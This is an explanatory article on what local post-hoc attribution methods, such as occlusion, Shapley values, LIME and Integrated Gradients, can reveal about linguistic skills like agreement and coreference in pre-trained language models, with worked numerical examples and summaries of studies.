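# What local post-hoc explanations can and cannot show about the linguistic skills of pre-trained language models

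## What is being asked when a language model is tested for a linguistic skill?

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that first learns to predict words in large amounts of text and is then used, with or without further training, for tasks such as answering questions. Researchers test these models for linguistic skills, which are specific operations on language such as matching a verb to its subject or finding what a pronoun refers to. One common test is to pick a single answer from a finished model and work out which parts of the input the answer depended on. The result is called a local post-hoc explanation. Researchers need such explanations because a model can answer a question about a text correctly without performing the operation the question was meant to test.

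One question from SQuAD, a large collection of reading questions on Wikipedia passages, can be answered correctly with or without working out whom a pronoun refers to. The passage, about the philosopher Leo Strauss, contains the sentence "He was born in Germany" and later names Strauss as the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli*. The question is where the author of that book was born. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) uses this example to contrast two ways of reaching the answer. A careful reader works out that the author is Strauss and that "he" refers to Strauss, a step linguists call coreference resolution, and so answers Germany. A model could instead ignore the pronoun, look for a place because the question begins with "where", and choose Germany over the United States because Germany is closer to the word "born".

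### Three claims about a skill

In Definition 1, Ray Choudhury and colleagues credit a system with human-level competence at a task if and only if it performs the task correctly, relies mostly on information that a competent speaker of the language would also consider relevant, and does so consistently when the inputs change in ways that wouldn't trouble such a speaker.

The definition requires reliance on the right information as well as correct answers, because a model can answer correctly by using the place-name shortcut. A model could still meet both requirements from memory, since it may have stored the answers and the way to find them for a limited set of examples. The strategy must therefore also work on unfamiliar inputs. In the Strauss case, such an input might be "He was born, long before he moved to the United States, in Germany." Anyone who knows who "he" is can still answer correctly,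 but the shortcut gives the United States.

Under this definition, a system can make errors and still qualify, since people make them too. It can also use patterns that people don't yet know, provided experts could recognise them as relevant afterwards. Previously unknown drug interactions would meet this condition as a basis for predicting health outcomes, but the release dates of Marvel films would not. The definition compares the system with a careful reader. Many people skim, and someone in a hurry may well answer the Strauss question by picking the nearest place name.

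Accuracy, the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, bears only on the first of these claims. Two models that work in different ways will get the same score if both ways lead to the same answers on the test items, as they often do on ordinary ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) discusses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by accepting any conclusion whose words all occur in the first sentence. A model that used the second method would wrongly draw the same conclusion from "The actor was paid by the judge."

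Training does little to correct that rule if few examples contradict it. In MNLI, a standard training set for the task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, so a model could fit them by keeping the rule and adding an exception for "not". A test set from the same source will tend to have the same imbalance, so a model could be expected to score high on it with either strategy.

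Psychologists have long faced this problem, because personality traits can't be measured directly either. They use the term construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. The paper reviews 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and finds that 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies one classical criterion to benchmarks, which is that tests of the same ability should agree more closely with each other than with tests of unrelated abilities. Meeting this criterion helps to show that a pronoun test measures something specific, but it doesn't show how a model reached a particular answer. Researchers use explanations to investigate that.

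### What an explanation is an explanation of

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the surname Brabin may become "bra" and "bin". In pre-training, developers give the model a large amount of unlabelled text and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts tokens well. BERT, the model used in much of the research on linguistic skills, learned to fill in hidden words. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled examples of one task, such as passages with questions and answers. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) describes the field as having converged on this two-stage approach.

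Larger models often skip the task-specific stage. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a user can instead describe the task in a prompt, and that developers turn such a base model into a chat assistant by fine-tuning it on example responses and human feedback. These stages matter when testing a skill because a model can learn a shortcut at any of them. For example, it may have learned to link "where" with place names from its reading questions or from much earlier training.

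Zhao and colleagues call an explanation local if it accounts for the model's prediction on one specific input, and global if it gives a broad understanding of how the model works. For example, a list of the words that mattered for the prediction "Germany" is local, while a statement that the model resolves pronouns whenever it answers questions about people is global. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) adds an intermediate kind, the class explanation, which covers everything the model puts under one label, such as "positive review". Claims about skills are general, so anyone who starts from local explanations has to generalize from individual cases.

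An explanation is post-hoc if a separate procedure computes it after the model has been trained. The alternative is to build the model to be interpretable. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a question-answering network that first writes a small program, such as "find the mentions, filter them, take the largest number". A person can read the program but may not be able to tell how the network arrived at it, so even this model is only partly interpretable.

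Researchers disagree about which kind to trust. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may be unable to tell which cases those are. Madsen and colleagues defend post-hoc methods, pointing out that these methods leave the model's performance unchanged and work on models already in use, while interpretable designs take effort for each new task and are rare in industry.

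In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the claim that a design is "inherently interpretable" also needs to be verified. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a network weights some tokens more than others. Researchers had treated these weights as ready-made explanations, but later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

Rudin's advice to use a simpler model is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, where simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. It is less helpful for finding out how an existing language model handles a pronoun, because a replacement would no longer be the model under study. Rudin's criticism of the accuracy of post-hoc explanations still applies in full.

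### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a method marks "he" and "Leo Strauss" as the words behind the answer "Germany". Most readers will find this convincing because they would have used those words themselves. If the model in fact took the place name nearest to "born", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would mark "where", "born" and "Germany", even though this would look like poor reasoning to readers.

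Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme hypothetical system that displays a heat-map, colouring the input words by their supposed importance. It colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the system because a sensible-looking heat-map goes with a correct answer. It would therefore score well on a test that measured only whether explanations help people, even though the colours don't show how the model reached any answer.

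One common design carries a milder version of that system's risk. Developers sometimes train a second component to write a sentence justifying the model's output, using justifications that people wrote as examples. The component learns to produce the kind of sentence people write, but nothing in its training requires the sentence to reflect what the first model computed.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin considers a model that forecasts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, an explanatory model could reproduce most of the forecasts with a rule about race. A judge who relied on that explanation would wrongly conclude that the original model uses race. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible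 but unfaithful may be the worst case.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They reject comparison with human-made answer keys for the same reason. A faithful explanation of a mistake should expose the mistake, but scoring against an answer key favors explanations that resemble good reasoning. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

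This problem affects any test of a linguistic skill, and Definition 1 does not remove it. The claim about reliance includes a human standard, since the information must be what a competent speaker would find relevant. So a researcher has to write down in advance which words those are, and then check whether the explanation picks them out. If it does, the model may rely on the right words, or the method may tend to pick out words that people also favour, such as names and nouns. Agreement with the human standard supports the claim about the model only if there is separate reason to think the method is faithful.

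Such reasons are hard to find, because nobody can directly compare an explanation with the model's reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers instead assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can differ between tasks and models. An explanation is also an approximation that loses information, so anyone who looks hard enough will find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some neighbourhoods of inputs but not others.

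### Information in the model and information in use

Some researchers examine the network's internals rather than its input. As a model processes a sentence, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, the token's internal representation. Researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict some property from those numbers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, illustrate this with tense. The researcher freezes a model trained on natural language inference, collects its representations of many sentences, and trains the probe to predict from them whether the main verb is past or present. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the representations contain information about tense.

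A probe that successfully recovers tense does not show that the model uses tense to do its job. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) states that a successful probe provides "no evidence for or against the actual use of this information". For example, even if a probe could recover, from the numbers for "he" in the Strauss passage, that the word refers to Strauss, the part of the network that selects the answer might still rely on the distance between "Germany" and "born".

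*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) turns the distinction into a definition. Let *O* be the input, *f* the classifier, and *M* the property of interest. Then *f* uses *M* if, for some pair of values *m*₁ and *m*₂,

*P*(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₁)) ≠ *P*(*f*(*O*) | do(*M* = *m*₂)).

The "do" means that an experimenter sets the property to a value rather than observing the value it already has. The property is in use if changing it changes the distribution of outputs. To see that a property can be readable without being in use, suppose a probe recovers *M* from the representation, but the classifier's output depends only on another quantity *Z*, which stays the same when *M* changes. Then *M* is readable, but setting it to any value makes no difference to the output.

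Neuroscientists make the same distinction. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) points out that decoding a stimulus from brain activity shows that the information is present, while calling the activity a representation adds the functional claim that other regions read the information out and that it affects behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to artificial networks and recommends removing or changing the information to see whether later computation changes as expected.

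Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's "use criterion", which concerns whether a system uses the information its internal activity carries about a property to perform a particular task. A model might use a noun's grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are" but ignore it when judging whether a review is favourable. The claim that a model uses number is therefore incomplete unless it names the task.

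Unlike probes, explanations that score input words are meant to show what a model's output depended on. An attribution score is a number for how much one word contributed to one prediction. A linguistic skill is an operation, however, and the score does not show which operation the model performed on the word. If "he" gets a high score in the Strauss passage and the score is faithful, the answer depended on that word. The model may have followed the pronoun back to Strauss, or it may have treated "he" as a sign that the sentence is about a person and is a likely place to find a birthplace.

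## How do local post-hoc methods produce an explanation?

Most local post-hoc methods start from a trained model, one input, and one number in the model's output, such as its score for the answer "Germany". They return an attribution score for each word in the input. A positive score usually means that the word raised the number, and a negative score that it lowered it. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate what the number would have been without the word.

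We can compare these methods on an invented example. A model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and must continue with "are" or "is". The number to explain is its score for "are" minus its score for "is", which is positive when the model favours the correct plural. Suppose we replace one or both nouns with a neutral symbol and record the following values.

| Nouns left in the sentence | Score for "are" minus "is" |
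|---|---|
| "keys" and "cabinet" | 2.0 |
| only "keys" | 3.0 |
| only "cabinet" | −1.5 |
| neither | 0 |

### Taking words out

Occlusion is the simplest method. The user replaces one word with a neutral symbol, runs the model again, and records how far the output falls:

*a*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without word *i*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for the full input *x*. Scoring a sentence of *n* words requires *n* + 1 runs of the model and no access to its internals. In the example, "keys" gets 2.0 − (−1.5) = 3.5 and "cabinet" gets 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0. These scores add up to 2.5, but the output was 2.0.

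Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the full sentence and its output for the blanked one. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the words. Starting from the blanked sentence, the user puts the words back one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages each word's changes over all possible orders. Putting "keys" back raises the output from 0 to 3.0 if it comes first and from −1.5 to 2.0 if it comes second. These are changes of 3.0 and 3.5, so its Shapley value is 3.25. For "cabinet" the changes are −1.5 and −1.0, so its value is −1.25. The two values sum to 2.0, the total change in output.

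For *n* words the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of words that leaves out word *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only those words are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the words in *S* come before word *i* in a random order.

Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the two nouns have a joint effect. Separately, the nouns contribute 3.0 and −1.5, which makes 1.5, but together they produce 2.0. The extra 0.5 is a feature interaction, and it disappears if either noun goes. Occlusion therefore counts the whole 0.5 towards both words, while the Shapley calculation gives each word half. Someone who wants to know what deleting "keys" would do to this sentence should use 3.5. Someone who wants to divide the output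 among the words should use 3.25. (Interaction methods report the 0.5 separately.)

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a mathematical argument for the Shapley division. They considered all methods that explain an output as a constant plus one score for each feature present, and they asked for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the constant and the scores add up to the model's output.
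- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its score does not fall.

They proved that only Shapley values have all three. But the result applies only once someone has defined *v*(*S*), which is hard to do for text. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, defines it as the model's average output over inputs that share the features in *S*. For "keys" alone, that would be an average over all the sentences with "keys" in that position. Nobody can compute this exactly, so users usually assume that the features vary independently, or substitute a neutral value for the missing ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging over realistic inputs and substituting values independently give the same result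 only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

The other difficulty is that an exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of words, and 20 words have 1,048,576 subsets. Users therefore sample random orders or use the regression method described next.

### Fitting a simple formula to altered copies

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the model near one input with a formula simple enough to read. The program makes many copies of the input, each with a random selection of words removed, and runs the model on all of them. It describes each copy by a list *z*′ of ones and zeros that records which words are still there. Then it fits a linear formula to the outputs:

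*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*′₁ + … + φₙ*z*′ₙ

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′) ]², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

*D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as *D* grows. The user also limits the explanation to *K* words. The program first selects the *K* words and then fits a weight for each, so the explanation is a short list of words with their positive or negative weights.

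The weights on the copies affect the result. Suppose that in the "keys" example the full sentence gets weight 1, each copy with one noun missing gets 0.5, and the copy with both missing gets 0.1. The best fit then gives 3.4 to "keys" and −1.1 to "cabinet". Equal weights would give 3.25 and −1.25, the Shapley values. Leaving out the copy with both nouns missing would give 3.5 and −1.0, the occlusion scores. The three fits use the same model and sentence and differ only in what the user counts as a "nearby" input.

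Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the fit return Shapley values for any number of words. Their version, Kernel SHAP, uses

π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [ (*M* choose |*z*′|) × |*z*′| × (*M* − |*z*′|) ]

where *M* is the number of features and |*z*′| the number still present. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the blank one, which forces the formula to match the model exactly at both. In the example, the constant must therefore be 0 and the two scores must sum to 2.0. The copies with one noun count equally, and the closest fit is again 3.25 and −1.25. With longer inputs, the program samples copies instead of running all of them, so the scores are estimates.

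Ribeiro and colleagues used such a list to find a flaw that a classifier's accuracy did not reveal. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" and got 94% of held-out messages right. For one message, LIME returned words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear formula may poorly describe a model that is very non-linear even close to the input. The user can check this by measuring how well the formula predicts the model's outputs for the sampled copies.

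### Following the gradient

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding, ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, is a list of the same length. For each number in the embedding, it gives the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass through the network yields the gradients for every token in the input.

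The plain gradient method scores a word by the size of this list, for example its length as a vector, ‖∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ‖. A large score means that the output is sensitive to small changes in the word's embedding. The score doesn't show whether the word raised or lowered the output. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ

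This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes at a constant rate as the embedding shrinks.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable case in which that assumption fails. The function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give *x* a score of zero, even though *x* is the only reason the output is 1. Something similar may happen when a language model is so sure of "are" that a slight change to "keys" makes almost no difference.

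Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input *x*′ to the actual input *x*. The baseline input stands for the absence of the words. For each number *i* in the embeddings,

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real sentence. In the one-variable case with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

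The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the path is the sum, over all the numbers in the embeddings, of each number's gradient times its difference *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. Adding up this rate over the whole path gives the total change in the output, which Integrated Gradients splits into one part for each number.

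A program approximates the integral with an average over a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check the total each time and add points if it is off. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, used eight points, which makes the check more important.

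The four values in the "keys" example don't determine any gradients, because they only cover cases where each noun is fully present or fully absent. One rule that fits them is 3*a* − 1.5*b* + 0.5*ab*, where *a* and *b* run from 0 to 1 and measure how far "keys" and "cabinet" are present. At the full sentence, gradient times input then gives 3.5 and −1.0, as occlusion does. Integrated Gradients gives 3.25 and −1.25, as the Shapley calculation does. Real networks don't follow such a simple rule, and the methods in each pair then give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). The first input is always the smaller one along the straight path between them, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley values are one half each, because neither input raises the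 output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

SmoothGrad addresses another weakness of gradients, which can change sharply between almost identical inputs. It adds random noise ε to the embeddings many times and averages the gradients ∂*f*(*x* + ε)/∂*x*ᵢ. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it so that the total stays the same at every layer. DeepLIFT does much the same with the difference between the output and its value at a reference input. These last two methods are fast, but Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that always give the same outputs and showed that the methods score them differently. Gradients don't have this problem, because they depend only on how the output varies with the input.

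Attention weights measure how strongly one step inside the network draws on each position, not how the output would change if a word were missing. They give an incomplete picture because information can also reach the output by other routes, as Sundararajan and colleagues note for recurrent networks with attention.

### Editing the input so that the right answer changes

A counterfactual input tests a model without scoring any words. The researcher edits the input so that the correct answer changes in a known way, runs the model on both versions, and sees whether it gets both right. The result is a pass or a fail for each pair:

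*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x̃*) = *ỹ*, where *ỹ* ≠ *y*

For "The keys to the cabinet", a suitable edit is "The key to the cabinets", which needs "is" instead of "are". A model that always chose the plural verb would fail this pair, and so would one that matched the verb to the nearest noun.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues used edits of this kind on reading questions. One question was which of two films came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932). Changing only "earlier" to "later" reverses the answer, so a model that always chose the film named last would get the first version right and the second wrong. To test coreference, they inserted a sentence into a passage that quoted the composer Górecki as having had an aunt in Auschwitz. The question was the last name of the person with that aunt. The edited passage introduced a nephew named Mike Wazowski and said that "he"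 had the aunt, so the right answer became Wazowski. Górecki's name stayed in the text and could still mislead a model that favoured the most frequent name.

Such an edit tests a skill more directly than an attribution score does, because the researcher designs it around an operation such as comparing two dates. It also takes more work. Ray Choudhury and colleagues could swap comparison words automatically, since only six forms occurred in their sample, but they wrote the 100 coreference edits by hand. If the model answers both versions correctly, this rules out only the strategies that would have failed on one of them. Adversarial examples are also edited inputs, but their edits leave the correct answer unchanged and are meant to make the model answer wrongly.

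### Choosing the output and the tokens

Madsen and colleagues stress that a method which scores input words can explain only one number at a time, while a language model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The user therefore has to choose which score to explain. If the model made a mistake, the user can explain the score for the answer it gave or for the correct answer. Reading models like those Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested produce two scores for each token, one for being the start of the answer and one for being the end. The researchers explained only the start score, after finding on 100 comparison questions that averaging the two barely changed how occlusion ranked the words. The "keys" example explains the difference between the scores of two candidate words, which researchers call a contrastive explanation.

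Researchers must also choose whether to explain the raw score, or logit, or the probability that the model computes from it. If "are" and "is" were the only options, the four values in the example would correspond to probabilities for "are" of 0.88, 0.95, 0.18 and 0.50. Occlusion would then give 0.70 for "keys" and −0.07 for "cabinet", so "cabinet" would matter about a tenth as much as "keys", compared with more than a quarter as much on the raw scores. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explained logits with its gradient methods and probabilities with its version of occlusion, so any difference between those results could come partly from the choice of output.

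That study also had to handle words that the model splits into several tokens. If the word to be predicted had several pieces, the study explained only the first. The same problem arises in the input, where people want one score for a name such as "Brabin" but the model receives "bra" and "bin". With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, the user can add the scores of the pieces without changing the total. This can fail with occlusion. If the model can recognise the name from either piece, hiding one piece at a time changes nothing and both get zero, although hiding them together might change the answer. Users of Kernel SHAP sometimes group whole phrases to save time, as Madsen and colleagues describe. Twelve tokens have 4,096 subsets and four phrases have 16, but the scores then don't distinguish between the words inside a phrase.

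### Choosing a baseline input

Every method that compares a word's presence with its absence needs a baseline to represent absence. Sarpong and Commey show how much the scores depend on this choice, using the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives each variable 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), but gives the first variable 0 and the second 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are correct, because the scores divide up the difference in output between the baseline and the input, and changing the baseline changes the comparison. In the "keys" example, the model was neutral on the sentence without its nouns. If it had already favoured "are" by 0.6, the Shapley values would have summed to 1.4 instead of 2.0.

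Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no information and produces an output near zero. For images they use a black picture, and for text they use all-zero embeddings, which do not correspond to any word. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero embedding represents a completely unimportant word.

Later papers have used several other baselines. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, the mask token, the padding token that fills up short inputs, and the average of all the embeddings. Each of these baselines keeps the markers for the start and end of the text, so those markers get no credit. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* likewise leaves the fixed parts of the prompt unchanged, and replaces the user's text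 with padding and the picture with a black image. The 2025 paper also lists a separate baseline for each word, which replaces only that word with the mask token. By completeness, the word's total score is then exactly its occlusion score. An apparent difference between methods can therefore be partly a difference between baselines.

The mask token is a natural choice for BERT because it stood for hidden words throughout pre-training. Models trained only to predict the next word have no such token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that these models never learn a state meaning "no information at this position", so whatever the user puts there is an unfamiliar input, and the change in output may reflect that unfamiliarity. It proposes including masked text when training future models, which does not help with existing ones.

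Results for Integrated Gradients on large language models seem to conflict. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that it performed poorly with an all-zero baseline, with scores concentrated on the earliest tokens regardless of the text. *GrAInS* (2025) found it the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Both findings could be right if the other methods performed even worse, or if the results differed because of the baseline and the way of computing word scores. A user can't assume that a setting that worked for one model will work for another.

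### From a list of numbers to one score per word

Gradient methods produce one value for each dimension of a token's embedding, so the user has to combine several hundred values into a single score. Adding them up gives a signed score and, for Integrated Gradients, preserves completeness. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds them up, so a positive score marks a token that drives the model towards its output and a negative score marks one that suppresses that output. The user can instead take a norm, which measures the overall size of the values and ignores their signs. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares.

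The sum, the L1 norm and the L2 norm can rank words very differently. Suppose a word's embedding had only two numbers, with values of 2.0 and −1.9. The sum is 0.1, which makes the word look irrelevant, while the L1 norm of 3.9 and the L2 norm of about 2.8 make it look important. Signs can also be lost at a later step. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* adds up signed values but then reports each token's share of the absolute total. Under that rule, the Shapley values for "keys" and "cabinet" would become 72% and 28%, and a reader could no longer tell that "cabinet" counted against "are".

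Published advice on this choice conflicts. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) report that the vector norm performed much worse than gradient times input in their preliminary work. Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose the L2 norm for Integrated Gradients because it was the only option to pass a check on random groups of words. They split the words of each input into two random groups and tested whether one group had a significantly higher average score. This happened in 5.2 to 7.3% of cases with the L2 norm, and in 11.3 to 28.9% with the L1 norm and the product of gradient and input. A test at the 5% level should find a difference between random groups about 5% of the time, so the L2 norm's rate was close to the expected one.

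Ding and Koehn's detailed results are more mixed than their summary. They measured how often nouns that match the predicted word in number or gender outscored nouns that don't. With SmoothGrad, the norm did worse than gradient times input for all three types of network on all four test sets. For the LSTM on newspaper sentences, the norm passed in 54% of cases and gradient times input in 78%. With plain gradients, the norm did better for the LSTM, at 68% against 45%. For the Transformer, the design that BERT also uses, the norm was slightly better on the newspaper sentences and worse on the other three sets. The test also disadvantages the norm, because some nouns should get negative scores and a norm can't be negative.

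The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. Ding and Koehn checked whether scores favour the expected words, and reported norms only for plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Ray Choudhury and colleagues checked whether Integrated Gradients produces meaningless differences between random groups. The L2 norm is the safer choice for comparing the average scores of two groups, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues went on to do, but a method that scored words at random would also pass their check. A researcher who needs to know whether "cabinet" pushed the model towards "is" needs a signed score, and should run the random-group check on it first.

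## Do attribution scores pick out the right word in grammatical agreement?

Different methods can score the same sentence differently for the same model, so researchers need test cases in which they know beforehand which word should matter. Subject-verb agreement seems to provide them. In "The children with the telescope are home", the verb is plural because "children" is plural, and "telescope" does not affect it. A good explanation of "are" should therefore give "children" the highest score.

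Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, chose agreement partly because it can depend on distant words. Compare "the children in the green house said that the big telescope" with "the children in the green house who broke the big telescope". The next verb is singular after the first and plural after the second, although both end in "the big telescope". Parsers (programs that analyse sentence structure) can also find the subject automatically, so a test can cover a million sentences.

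Asking people to mark the important words would be slower, and their answers may not match what a model has learned. Poerner and colleagues give the example of the surname "Kolstad", which occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A topic classifier therefore probably learns to associate the name with electronics. One explanation method marked the name as relevant but the human annotator did not, so scoring the method against the annotation would penalize it for an explanation that is probably correct.

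Grammar makes a firmer answer key than annotators' opinions, though a model can still arrive at the correct verb form in some other way.

### The pointing game

Poerner and colleagues trained four small recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of the earlier words. Each network saw the words before a verb in a Wikipedia sentence and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. In what they call the pointing game, the researchers looked only at the word with the highest attribution score for each prediction. The attribution method scored a hit if the prediction was correct and that word was the subject.

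They compared the methods with two baselines, a random word and the word directly before the verb. The table gives the share of hits over about 1.4 million correct predictions, as a range across the four networks.

| Method | Subject has the highest score |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 86–91% |
| DeepLIFT | 85–91% |
| Occlusion of one word | 85–91% |
| Integrated Gradients | 78–90% |
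| Gradient times input | 56–81% |
| LIME variant for text | 62–67% |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 19–63% |
| Word directly before the verb | 66–67% |
| Random word | 27% |

The word before the verb is the subject in two thirds of these sentences, so always choosing that word would do about as well as a method with a hit rate of 65%. The LIME variant did no better than this baseline. It learns from fragments of at most six words, so it can't detect a dependency between words that are further apart. The gradient norm did worse than random choice on two of the networks.

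A looser rule, which also covers wrong predictions, counts a hit if the highest-scoring word is any noun with the grammatical number the network predicted. When the networks were wrong, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 52–63% under this rule, compared with 12–13% for a random word. So even one of the best methods often failed to find a noun that could have misled the network.

Some of those failures may be faults in the scoring. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" signals a plural, but a method gets no credit for picking it because it isn't a noun. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute percentages unreliable, and argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That is true if the faults affect all methods equally, but a method that correctly reported a model's use of "few" would lose more points than one that missed it.

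### Cues and attractors

Ding and Koehn extended the test to full language models, and to the gender of pronouns as well as the number of verbs. They divided the nouns before the predicted word into cues, which match its correct form in number or gender, and attractors, which don't. If *C* is the set of cues, *A* the set of attractors and ψ(*w*) the score of word *w*, a method passes when

max ψ(*w*) over *C* > max ψ(*w*) over *A*

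provided that the model chose the correct form. If the model chose the wrong form, the inequality is reversed, because the attractor should then be to blame. For "The keys to the cabinet", the Shapley values of 3.25 for "keys" and −1.25 for "cabinet" would pass if the model chose "are".

They built four test sets:

- PTB has 1,448 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank and tests verb number.
- Syneval has 6,280 template sentences, such as "the consultant that loves the parents", and also tests verb number.
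- CoNLL has 586 document excerpts, usually several hundred words long, and tests the gender of a pronoun. The nearest mention of a person always has the wrong gender.
- Winobias has 1,000 template sentences, such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", and tests whether the model expects a female or male pronoun next. Either would be acceptable, so Ding and Koehn arbitrarily treated the female one as correct.

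A language model's score for a particular verb depends on more than grammatical number. For example, "polling station" makes "vote" more likely after "At the polling station people". To remove such influences, Ding and Koehn replaced each model's final layer with a new one that predicts only a tag, such as "plural" or "feminine", and trained only this layer.

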